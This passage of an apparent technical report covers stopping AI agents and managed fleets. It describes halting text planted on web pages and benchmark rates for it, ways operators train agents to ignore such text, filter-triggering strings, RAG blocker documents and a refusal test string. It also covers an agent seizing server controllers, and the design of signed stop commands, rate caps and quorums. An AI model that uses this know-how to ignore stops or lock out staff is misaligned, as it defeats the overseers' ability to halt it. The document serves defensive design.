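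*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) proposes using the same weakness for defence. It distinguishes internal kill switches, which change the agent itself and require privileged access to the model or the software that runs it, from external ones, which act only through what the agent encounters. Anyone who controls a web page that the agent visits can deploy an external switch. The boundary is not entirely clean, since the paper counts the inference pipeline as internal but later lists a shutdown by the provider as external. It is more useful for a buyer to know whether the stop depends on the model's compliance. Control Room's does not, because the engine withholds output whether or not the model complies, whereas text on a web page works only if the model acts on it.

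The paper's benchmark, KILLBENCH, measures how often models do. Lee and colleagues gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful prompts covering eight kinds of task, such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. They used four models in the main tests (GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6) and added a version of Qwen3.5 without its safety training. In every run, the second page that the agent visited contained one of four kinds of halting text:

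- a direct command to stop
- a legal warning that cites computer-misuse statutes
- a string of characters optimised by software against a different model
- a text called AutoGuard, which an automated search had selected for convincing a range of models that their task was illegitimate.

The main score is the share of agents that halted as soon as they encountered the text, before doing anything harmful, excluding those that had already refused on their own. AutoGuard averaged 47.1%, the direct command 46.3%, the legal warning 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. The best single result was 98.1%, for AutoGuard against Grok-4.3 in a version that also processed images. Averaged over all four texts, GPT-5.2 halted in 46.2% of cases and Gemma4 in 8.9%.

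An agent's operator can prepare it to resist halting text. When the agent's standing instructions told it to ignore such text on web pages, the average halt rate fell from 62.9% to 7.7% for the direct command and from 56.8% to 16.4% for AutoGuard. Removing a model's safety training made less difference than one might expect. The Qwen3.5 model without it still halted in 39.5% of runs with AutoGuard, although the legal warning almost never stopped it.

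These rates are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast. The test delivered the text to every agent that reached the second page, whereas a real agent might skip the page or drop that part of it. The researchers ran each combination once, so the small differences, such as AutoGuard's lead over the direct command, mean little. They recorded whether each agent halted, but not whether the agents that carried on would have succeeded in doing harm.

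### Setting off an AI model's own safeguards

An attacker can also stop an AI service from answering users by triggering its safety filter. Many services pass requests and answers through a separate model that blocks harmful content. Most researchers who study these filters look for harmful text that gets through, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for harmless-seeming text that gets blocked. They found strings of about 30 characters that made Meta's Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97% of requests when inserted into users' prompts. That result assumes the attacker has a copy of the filter to experiment on, which is realistic for Llama Guard because Meta publishes it. The attacker also needs a way to insert the string into prompts, for example by tampering with a template that many users share.

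*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes an attack that needs less access. It targets systems that search a collection of documents before answering a question. Adding one "blocker" document to the collection could make the system decline a chosen question, citing a supposed lack of information or safety risk. Anyone who can add to a company's wiki or support forum may have that much access. The user sees a polite refusal and has little reason to suspect an attack.

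Some providers have themselves created a trigger that stops their models. Anthropic's developer documentation includes a test string that makes its Claude models refuse, so that developers can test how their software handles a refusal. In his blog post *Blocking Claude*, the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury reported that the string also ends the conversation when Claude reads it in a file or web page. Kingsbury wanted to keep an AI system away from his own writing, but someone could put the same string in a shared document or public comment to disable another person's agent.

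A provider can close this gap by accepting a test string only from the developer's account and ignoring it in anything the model fetches. False alarms from filters are harder to eliminate, but the operator can limit how much they interrupt, for example by discarding the page that set off the filter and letting the agent continue with the rest of its task. That gives up some protection if the page has already influenced the agent, so a task involving payments or personal data might still need to stop altogether.

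### Can defenders rely on halting text?

The case for halting text is that a website's owner usually has no other way to stop a stranger's agent. The owner doesn't know who runs the agent, can't revoke its permissions and may not be able to reach the model's provider in time. A text that stops even a third of malicious agents is better than nothing, and adding it to a page takes almost no effort.

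The main drawback is the effect on legitimate agents. Lee and colleagues tested the same texts on GPT-5.2 agents doing 250 harmless tasks. In the table, the halted share counts all harmful prompts given to GPT-5.2, including those it refused before reaching the text.

| Text on the page | Malicious agents halted by it | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
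| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The direct command stopped about half of the malicious agents and nearly all of the legitimate ones. AutoGuard did better because it appeals to the model's judgement of the task, but it still stopped nearly three quarters of the legitimate work.

The damage looks worse when most visiting agents are legitimate. If one in 100 is malicious and the benchmark's rates hold, then over 10,000 visits AutoGuard would halt about 50 of the 100 malicious agents and ruin about 5,600 legitimate tasks, or 112 for each malicious agent halted. The number of malicious agents halted would match the number of legitimate tasks ruined only on a page where more than half of the visiting agents were malicious. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the text to places where harm is concentrated, such as payment pages and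 tools for exporting data in bulk. This helps, but people also send legitimate agents to payment pages. A better place is a decoy page that no legitimate agent has any reason to open.

The benchmark's rates may also overstate how well the text works in practice, because malicious operators can choose a model that rarely halts or instruct the agent to ignore such text. An honest business has no particular reason to do either. Developers are also working to make their models resist planted instructions, because criminals use them too. A model that learns to ignore a criminal's text on a web page will probably ignore the site owner's as well, unless it can tell the two apart.

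Halting text is therefore a reasonable extra barrier for an owner's most sensitive pages, but nobody should count it as a remote stop when specifying how often a necessary stop may fail. Lee and colleagues call it a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for stating limits that agents must respect. Until then, the operator of a legitimate agent should treat a web page's instruction to halt like any other unverified claim. The agent can pause that task and report the text to its user, who decides whether to continue.

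## Securing the management systems that can disable many machines at once

The management plane is the set of consoles, accounts and networks through which an operator configures, updates, locks or wipes many machines. An attacker who takes it over does not need to forge a signal, because the machines are designed to carry out its commands. PayTeck's website was a small example of a management plane. A large company may manage tens of thousands of laptops and phones in the same way.

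An intruder in the management system can use its existing lock, wipe or update commands without putting malware on each machine. The machines accept these commands as genuine because they come from the operator's system, so authentication doesn't help. Intruders can also do damage by changing ordinary settings. In October 2026, intruders raised the temperatures of supermarket fridges and freezers at about 700 sites in France, in some cases to as much as 50 °C, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* (2026).

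An update sent from one central system can accidentally disable millions of computers. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not start up to receive a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand.

### The attack on Viasat's modems

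On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack cut off tens of thousands of customers of KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband in Europe. According to the *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* by Viasat, the American company that owns the satellite, the intruder got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff reach a private network from outside. The intruder then moved through the trusted management network to the part that runs the service, and sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could not reconnect.

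The staff were already dealing with another attack. Shortly after 3 a.m. UTC, modems in Ukraine had begun flooding the network with traffic. Viasat and Skylogic, the company that ran this part of the network on Viasat's behalf, were trying to force those modems offline when others began dropping off the network. Starting at about 4:15, large numbers of modems across Europe disconnected over about 45 minutes.

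Viasat's description does not specify what the commands ran. Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack* reports that the security company SentinelOne attributed the damage to a data-wiping program called AcidRain. According to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*, SentinelOne said Viasat had confirmed that the program was consistent with the attack. SentinelOne's account is compatible with Viasat's description, because a genuine management command can deliver a destructive program. Malware therefore probably played a part, but the intruder did not have to break into the modems one by one.

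Although a factory reset could fully restore a modem, Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was the most efficient way to reconnect customers when an over-the-air update could not quickly fix their modems.

The attack also cut the German manufacturer Enercon's remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany and neighbouring countries that relied on the satellite link. The turbines kept generating under their own automatic control, but Enercon could not have used that link to stop one that developed a fault. Besides wrongly disabling modems, the attack therefore made it more likely that a faulty turbine would keep running.

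### The wiping of Stryker's devices

Stryker, an American company that makes surgical equipment and hospital beds, suffered a cyberattack on 11 March 2026. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm that the attack disrupted the company's Microsoft systems worldwide, as well as ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Shipping delays postponed some operations that needed personalised implants. The company says its medical products were unaffected and remained safe to use.

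A week later, CISA (2026) cited the attack in an alert about intruders who misuse legitimate endpoint management software, which companies use to control their staff's laptops and phones. CISA urged organisations to secure Microsoft Intune, a widely used example. Microsoft and Stryker both contributed to the alert, so it is strong evidence of how the attack worked, but it does not give the sequence of events or the number of devices wiped.

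According to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, an unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer that intruders at Stryker took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a Global Administrator account, which has the widest powers. The source said they then wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. SOCRadar, a security company, repeats the figure but notes that Stryker has not confirmed the full sequence. eSecurity Planet's *Iran-Linked Hacktivists Claim Wiper Attack on Stryker Systems* adds that some employees lost the contents of their own phones, which they had enrolled to read work email.

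The attackers, who call themselves Handala, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems and stolen 50 terabytes of data. The US Justice Department says that Iran's intelligence ministry ran the website where they took credit, and describes the site as part of a psychological operations campaign. The attackers had a motive to exaggerate, so the source's lower figure is more believable, though officials have not confirmed either one.

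Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) disclosed on 23 March that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, although the file could not spread. Early headlines and Stryker itself had initially said that the attack involved no malware. According to MassDevice, Stryker reported that it was fully operational again on 9 April, more than four weeks after the attack. The destructive part of the attack reportedly took three hours.

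### The controllers inside AI servers

Most servers in data centres contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that runs independently of the server's operating system and keeps working when the main machine is off. Staff use it to switch the server on or off and reinstall its software remotely. It can cut the power whatever the AI model on the server is doing, which makes it useful for stopping a model that resists. An intruder who took over many of these controllers could shut down a whole data centre. Replacing their firmware, the software built into the hardware, could be worse than cutting the power, because a server with corrupted firmware may not start again.

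Attackers have already exploited a flaw in such controllers. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed that an attacker could bypass the login of MegaRAC, AMI's controller software, which several server manufacturers use (CVE-2024-54085). That June, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In the entry, CISA did not identify the victims or say whether anyone lost power.

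The software that manages whole fleets can have similar flaws. Business Standard's *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in Fortinet's FortiClient EMS that could let someone without an account run commands on the management server. Strong passwords do little against such flaws, so operators have to install the manufacturer's fixes promptly and keep the controllers on a separate network that neither the internet nor ordinary office computers can reach.

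An AI company also has to protect the controllers from the models. On many servers, software with administrator rights on the main machine can send commands to the controller over an internal connection. An agent that gained those rights might change the controller's settings or lock staff out, so the company should disable that connection wherever it can.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in the United States in November 2026 raised suspicions of an attack through systems like these. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the outages were separate incidents linked to maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have explained their own outages in more detail, and neither found signs of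 an intruder.

Microsoft's failure did begin with a central update, a fix the company deployed in July to the gateway servers that handle traffic for its email service. A defect in the fix did no visible harm until 12 November, when heavier traffic and reduced capacity triggered it. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Microsoft had rolled the fix out gradually over several weeks, as ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains, but a gradual rollout catches only the faults that appear while it is under way.

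The FAA outage that halted flight departures nationwide on 13 November followed on-site work by a contractor replacing old telephone lines. Data flooded the network and made older equipment unstable. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* says the root cause was still unknown two days later. As a precaution, the FAA disabled one function on about 60 similar routers. Defenders also sometimes need to change many machines quickly, and any limit on mass commands will slow them down.

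### Separate accounts and second approvals

The first control is to give administrators a separate account for managing machines, which they never use for email or browsing. In its alert, CISA recommends giving each role only the permissions it needs for daily work, including limits on which devices it can act on. Someone who supports the laptops in one office should not be able to wipe those in another. CISA also recommends sign-in methods that resist phishing. The law firm Alston & Bird highlights another part of the alert, just-in-time access, which grants powerful rights only when an administrator needs them, so a stolen password would be less useful the rest of the time.

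These limits fail if an administrator with narrow powers can create an account with wider powers, as the intruders reportedly did at Stryker. The right to create accounts and change roles therefore needs as much protection as the wipe command.

The second control is to require another administrator's approval for mass actions, so that one stolen account is not enough to carry them out. CISA recommends this for device wiping and for changes to roles. But an intruder who exploits a flaw in the management server, as with Fortinet's software, may be able to skip the approval step. The operator therefore needs a further limit that still works when an intruder controls both the account and the console.

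### How fast a mass command should spread

A rate limit caps the number of machines that commands can affect in a given time. If an operator allows commands to reach 1% of the fleet every ten minutes, an intruder caught after half an hour will have disabled about 3% of the machines. But a genuine order to stop the whole fleet will take almost 17 hours.

Lowering the cap on how fast commands can reach the fleet reduces the share an intruder can disable, but it also slows a full stop of the fleet. If commands can reach a share *r* of the fleet per hour and the staff take *d* hours to catch an intruder, the intruder disables *r* × *d* of the fleet, and a full stop takes 1/*r* hours. The product of these two figures is *d*, whatever the cap, so only catching intruders sooner can improve one without worsening the other.

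| Cap per ten minutes | Disabled if caught after 30 minutes | Disabled if caught after 3 hours | Time for a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% | about 7 days |
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 5% | 15% | 90% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 10% | 30% | 100% | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The wiping at Stryker reportedly lasted three hours. Detecting an attack within half an hour may be optimistic if it starts at night or while the staff are busy with another attack, as they were at Viasat. The operator should measure its detection time in drills before choosing a cap.

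The share of machines disabled can also understate the harm. Large training runs split their work across thousands of servers that constantly wait for one another, so losing 1% of them may halt the whole run until staff restart it from a saved copy. An intruder could try to halt many runs by disabling one server in each. A company that trains models should therefore limit how many jobs, as well as how many servers, commands can interrupt.

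Different commands also need different caps. Hardly anyone has a good reason to wipe every laptop in a company within an hour, so a tight cap on wiping would rarely block legitimate work. The same is true of replacing server firmware. Pausing is easier to undo and more likely to be urgent, so it can have a looser cap.

If the cap on disable commands is a setting in the management console, an intruder with a Global Administrator account can probably switch it off. A separate gateway between the console and the machines can hold back commands above the cap, provided that different people administer the gateway and the machines accept commands only from it.

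### A separate path for the full stop

The cap doesn't hinder most genuine stops, because they involve few machines. With a 1% cap on a fleet of 10,000 servers, the operator can still immediately stop a model that runs on 100 of them. The 17-hour delay matters when the problem has spread across the fleet or nobody knows where it is. If the machines stop at a steady rate, the average one keeps running for more than eight hours after the order.

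An operator who might face such an emergency needs a second path for the full stop, with no cap on its speed. This path should be able to pause the machines but not wipe, update or restart them, so that an intruder who seizes it can cause an outage but can't destroy data. An AI company could build the path into its inference engines, as OpenAI did with Control Room, so that the servers stay running and undamaged.

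The path for a full stop needs its own accounts and network, because otherwise anyone who takes over the ordinary console can also trigger the full stop. It should require more than one person's approval and set off an alarm that everyone in charge will notice. It should also work when the usual management service is down. Microsoft (2026) lists Intune among the services that the November outage affected, so a company that relied on Intune to lock its devices might not have been able to lock them that day.

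An uncapped path gives attackers another way in, and it is an obvious target. The risk isn't worth taking for a company's office laptops, because the company can manage without stopping them all at once. A laboratory whose model might copy itself to other machines has a much stronger case for an uncapped path, since 17 hours could be far too long to wait.

### Recovering without the management system

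The last control is a way to restore the machines when the operator can't use the management system or no longer trusts it. The operator needs backups that no management account can delete, and offline copies of the software, recovery keys and restoration instructions. A few emergency accounts should work without the normal sign-in service. Staff also need another way to contact one another, because a mass wipe may leave them without phones or email.

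A backup service can give attackers a way into its customers' accounts. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026) reports that the software company ConnectWise suspended the service in October 2026 after an attacker used compromised credentials to get into customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group behind the attack used an AI agent to speed it up. The suspension would have cut off customers with no other backup from their copies while an intruder might have been damaging the originals.

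Restoring many machines at once can cause a second failure. When Microsoft's gateway servers came back in November, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they stopped responding again. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that restoring each server took five steps, including two restarts, and that engineers brought the servers back in groups.

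Repairing machines by hand takes much longer than disabling them with a command. If an intruder disables 10,000 servers and each takes a technician 15 minutes to repair, a team of 50 will need 50 hours to repair them all. If a rate limit held the intruder to 3% of the fleet, the same team would finish in an hour and a half.

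## Authenticating stop commands and requiring several approvals

A stop path for a whole fleet is safe only if the machines can tell a genuine order from a forged one. The railway signals carried no proof of who had sent them. A digital signature provides that proof. The person with triggering authority holds a private key, a very large secret number, and every machine stores the matching public key. Software combines the private key with the text of the command to produce the signature. The machine uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if anyone has altered a single character. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the holder must guard the private key closely but can share the public one openly. An intruder who takes a machine apart will find only the public key, which is useless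 for forging a stop command.

### What a stop command should contain

A signature proves that someone used a particular key to approve a particular text, so the text must specify exactly what should happen. Suppose a laboratory runs model A at two sites and wants to stop it at one of them.

| Part | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The duty officer's key | The machine can't check whether this person may stop this model |
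| Action and scope | Stop model A at the northern site | An intruder can turn a small stop into a large one |
| Sequence number | 418 | An intruder can record the command and reuse it |
| Expiry | 14:12, ten minutes after signing | An intruder can hold the command back and release it later |
| Signed receipt | Model A halted at 14:03 | The officer can't tell whether the stop worked |

The signed text must include the command's scope. If the officer signed only the word "stop" and the network added the address, an intruder on the network could send the same order to the southern site. The scope should also distinguish test systems from live ones, because staff will sign many stops during drills.

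The sequence number protects against replay. Suppose the laboratory stops the model on Monday and restarts it on Tuesday. Monday's command still has a valid signature, so a machine that checked only signatures would stop again whenever someone resent a recording of it. A machine that stores the last number it accepted, 418, will accept only higher numbers. It has to keep that number through a restart, and each signer needs a separate series. Otherwise two officers might both send number 419 in an emergency, and the machine would reject one of the commands.

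Sequence numbers don't prevent an intruder from holding back a command and delivering it later. An intruder could block command 418 on Monday and deliver it a month later, after the laboratory had dealt with the problem another way. If that officer had sent no other commands, 418 would still be next in sequence and the machine would accept it. The expiry time prevents this, but with a ten-minute limit, a genuine stop that takes 11 minutes to cross a congested network will also be rejected, so the sender should keep issuing new commands until a receipt comes back. Expiry also depends on the machine's clock. Anyone who set the clock a day ahead could make every genuine stop look expired, so the software that the stop commands are meant to control, including any AI agent, should not be able to change it.

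After a stop command, the machine should send a receipt confirming that the model has halted, since a machine may receive a command and fail to carry it out. The machine signs the receipt with its own key, which prevents an intruder from faking one to hide a blocked command. Commands and receipts belong in a log that the signers can add to but not edit. Restart commands need all the same safeguards, because a replayed restart could undo a stop.

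### Insiders with valid access

On 2 November 2017, Donald Trump's Twitter account went offline for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error and then said that a customer-support employee had deactivated the account on their last day, according to Fortune's *A Twitter Employee 'Inadvertently Deactivated' Trump's Account on Last Day at Work* (2017). Almost four weeks later, Bahtiyar Duysak, a temporary contractor, told TechCrunch that he had done it. Near the end of his final shift, he received an alert that someone had reported Trump's account and started deactivating it. The account went down hours later, and nobody has explained the delay. Fortune's *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump's Account* (2017) quotes him as saying, "I didn't do anything which I wasn't authorized to do." Twitter would not confirm his identity, though two anonymous sources also named him to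 BuzzFeed News.

MPR News' *Man who deactivated Trump's Twitter account* (2017) concluded that the outage was just a mistake. That is generous, because Duysak says he chose to act on the alert, even if he never expected the account to go down. If his story is true, requiring a signature would not have stopped him, because he would have signed the deactivation with his own valid key, for the right account, within the time limit. Requiring a second person to approve the deactivation of a head of state's account would probably have prevented the outage, and the hours of delay before the account went down left enough time for a colleague to review the request.

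Davis Lu's attack is harder to guard against because he never had to send a command. Lu was a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identifies the company as Eaton, a power management firm. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access, he began planting code that crashed servers and blocked logins. One program checked whether his account was still active in the company's directory and locked out every user if it was not. When the company disabled his account on 9 September 2019, the program locked out thousands of users around the world.

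According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, a jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. On 21 August 2025, he received four years in prison and three years of supervised release. That press release says the company had placed him on leave on the day of the lockout, but the department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* says the company had fired him. Both put the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

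The employer set off the lockout by cutting off a departing employee's access, which Texas Auto Center had failed to do. Signed stop commands would not have helped, since the harmful program was already running inside the company's systems. The useful control is to require a second developer to approve any code before it goes live. Before disabling an important account, an employer should also look for programs that depend on it. The same check applies to a legitimate stop that triggers when a credential disappears, because such a stop gives the credential's owner leverage over everyone else.

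### Splitting a key among several people

Both cases suggest requiring a quorum, in which at least *k* of *n* named holders must approve a command before it takes effect. The nuclear two-person rule is a quorum of people who are physically present. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key into *n* shares so that reconstructing it takes at least *k* of them.

Shamir's paper starts with 11 scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives the holders its heights at *x* = 1, 2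 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One holder alone has a single point, and a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere.

If the rule requires three holders, the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a scheme with threshold *k* uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Real schemes calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about the secret.

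Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive has a card with one share, and a signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir points out that the device holds no secret between uses and so needs no protection against inspection. But it holds the whole key during each use, and someone who had tampered with it could keep a copy and sign alone for as long as the key remained valid.

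Threshold signatures remove this weak moment. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a scheme in which holders have Shamir shares of a key but never put them together, so the key is protected in use as well as in storage, unlike with secret sharing alone. In the first round of signing, each participating holder generates single-use random numbers and sends a coordinator values derived from them. In the second, the coordinator sends out the command with everyone's values, and each holder uses their share to calculate a piece of the signature. The coordinator then adds up the pieces.

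A signature that a quorum produces with FROST passes the same check as one person's signature, so a machine needs only one public key and no information about the quorum. The FROST specification is an informational document from a research group and is expressly "not a standard", though people sometimes call it one.

Once the coordinator in FROST has chosen the participants, any one of them can prevent the signature by refusing or sending a faulty piece. This weakness matters more for a stop command than for a cheque. The coordinator can identify a faulty piece, drop that holder and start again, but this takes time. If a single trusted dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, the whole key also exists in one place at the start. Connolly and colleagues mention a way for the holders to generate the key jointly instead. They also recommend that holders check what they are signing, because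 a holder who approves whatever arrives adds no protection.

A simpler alternative is to give each holder a separate key and have the machine count valid signatures. The machine must store five public keys instead of one, but it can start counting as soon as signatures arrive, and an absent holder doesn't invalidate the others' signatures. The signatures also show who approved the stop, which an ordinary FROST signature doesn't. For a stop with only a few holders, this is usually the better choice unless the machines can check only one signature.

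### The key ceremony for the internet's root

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. DNSSEC, a security extension, adds signatures so that software can detect false answers. Each signature relies on a key that another key has signed, in a chain that begins with a single root key. Someone who stole the root key could make false answers look genuine across the internet, so its operator requires a quorum, meaning that several people must take part before the key can be used. This quorum is one of the best documented in the world.

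IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven people in four roles for a key ceremony, and nobody may hold two roles. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together. Two safe controllers, each from a different pair, give access to the signing devices and the materials that activate them. Three of seven crypto officers then unlock deposit boxes with their own physical keys. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups requires five of seven other people, who hold shares of it.

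The operator chose these numbers so that, if 5% of the people are dishonest, the chance of finding enough dishonest people is below one in a million. The officers' quorum alone would fall far short of that, because the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about 0.4%, or one in 270. With the two pairs of safe controllers added, and assuming just one administrator and one witness, the chance falls to about one in 11 million. Most of the protection therefore comes from requiring different roles. The calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others'.

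Ceremonies normally happen four times a year, and each signs the working keys for a three-month period, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. The February 2025 ceremony also replaced two officers, and the organisers reserved the following day in case they had to postpone it, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* shows. They broadcast the ceremony live and published the audit footage. Olaf Kolkman of the Internet Society, an officer for the Virginia site, called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* (Kolkman, 2017).

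The DNS root can wait for seven people to travel to a safe because their ceremony signs the working keys in advance, and operators use those keys every day until the next ceremony. An emergency stop can't wait that long, but an AI company could divide the work in the same way. A slow ceremony with many witnesses would appoint the holders of the stop keys for the next three months, and those holders would issue the stops. A stolen key would expire at the end of the three months.

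### How many approvals to require

Suppose a stop has five holders. When an emergency comes, each is reachable with probability 0.9. Each also has a probability of 0.02 of being compromised in a given year, meaning that someone who wants a wrongful stop controls the key. That person may be a thief or the holder. If the holders are independent, the chance that at least *k* of *n* are available, when each is available with probability *p*, is

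Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *pʲ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. For *k* = 2, the quorum fails if nobody is reachable (0.1⁵ = 0.00001) or if exactly one person is (5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045), so it succeeds with probability 0.99954. The same formula gives the chance of a wrongful stop, with 0.02 in place of 0.9.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a needed stop can go out | Chance that attackers can issue a stop |
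|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99999 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | 0.0038 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.00008 |
| 4 | 0.919 | 0.0000008 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.000000003 |

Requiring a second approval greatly reduces wrongful stops and adds little risk that the quorum will fail in an emergency. It cuts the yearly chance of a wrongful stop from about one in ten to one in 260, and the quorum still fails in only one emergency out of about 2,200. A third approval cuts that chance to about one in 13,000, but the quorum then fails in one emergency out of 117. Requiring all five would leave the system running in four emergencies out of ten.

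By these figures, the invented laboratory, which could allow one missed stop in 1,000 demands, can require two approvals but not three. The invented hospital could allow one in 50 and cared more about wrongful stops, so three approvals would suit it. In both cases, failures to reach a quorum use up part of the allowance, and failures of the monitor and the network have to fit within the rest.

A compromised holder might also refuse to approve a needed stop. If every compromised holder refused, a given holder could be counted on to approve only 88.2% of the time, and the failure rate with three approvals required would rise from 0.9% to 1.4%. Shamir noted that a threshold lets a large enough minority block an action. When three of five holders must approve, any three can block a stop by refusing.

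### Why the holders may fail together

The table is too optimistic because real holders can become unreachable for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an outage of the company's phone and sign-in systems makes all five unreachable during an emergency. The chance that a needed stop can go out is then about 0.99 with one approval, rather than 0.99999, and about 0.9895 with two. Adding a sixth holder who relies on the same systems would barely help.

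Shared software has a similar effect on wrongful stops. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a flaw in the signing app exposes every holder's key, the chance of a wrongful stop with three approvals rises about 14-fold, from 0.00008 to 0.0011. Raising the threshold to five doesn't help, because the flaw exposes all five keys. Holders should therefore use signing devices from at least two manufacturers, and a quorum should need approvals from both kinds. Each device should also display the command on its own screen. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the holders' laptops could show them a request to stop one job while they sign an order to stop the fleet.

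If all five key holders work for the same company, one manager can press them all to approve a stop or to stay silent, and they may all fear for their jobs. People who work together every day can also collude more easily. The DNSSEC officers come from different organisations. Kolkman worked for the Internet Society, and Martinez Cagnazzo served as an officer while working at LACNIC, which allocates internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean (*15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*, 2025). An AI company could give one or two keys to people outside the company and require at least one of those keys for any stop that affects the public. But outsiders may know less about the system and be slower to answer at night.

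Honest and independent holders can also all be wrong if an intruder fools them with false evidence or a forged official request. A quorum helps here only if at least some holders check the evidence through a separate channel, because five people reading the same false alert are not much better than one.

### Delay, lost keys and bypasses

Requiring several approvals also delays the stop. If five reachable holders have exponentially distributed response times averaging ten minutes each, and the system sends all five requests at once, the first approval arrives after two minutes on average, the second after four and a half, and the third after nearly eight. If it sends the requests one at a time, waiting for each answer, three approvals take half an hour on average. OpenAI's Control Room takes at most 35 seconds to act on an instruction, so in a system like that, the approvals could easily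 become the slowest part of the stop.

Losing keys makes missed stops more likely well before the quorum becomes impossible. With a threshold of three, five holders can lose two keys and still issue a stop. But the chance of failing to reach three holders with working keys rises from 0.9% to 5.2% after one loss, and to 27% after two. An operator should test every key regularly and replace a lost one within days.

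Shamir described a way to replace shares without changing the key, by drawing a new random curve through the same secret. Shares from the old curve can't be combined with shares from the new one, but they still work with one another. If three people leave over the years and all keep their shares from the same curve, they can still rebuild the key. The operator has to change the key itself once enough old shares to rebuild it may be in circulation.

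Changing the key means updating the public key on every machine, which can be slow. The operators of the DNSSEC root planned their first change for October 2017 and made it in 2018, according to Verisign (2026). IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) describes a plan to publish the new key nearly two years before the second change, scheduled for 11 October 2026. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS, reported before the change that more than 95% of the reporting servers had adopted the new key, but warned that those without it would fail completely. A machine with an outdated key for its stop commands would fail less visibly, because it would keep working normally while rejecting every genuine stop command. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by installing a second public key before delivery and keeping the matching private key offline until someone needs it.

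Most organisations will also want an emergency bypass in case they can't assemble the quorum. But if the bypass lets any single holder stop everything, attackers will use it, and the chance of a wrongful stop goes back to 9.6% however many approvals the normal path requires. A safer bypass has a narrower scope than the quorum's command, or pauses the system for an hour unless the quorum extends the pause. Organisations can also set lighter rules for stopping than for restarting.

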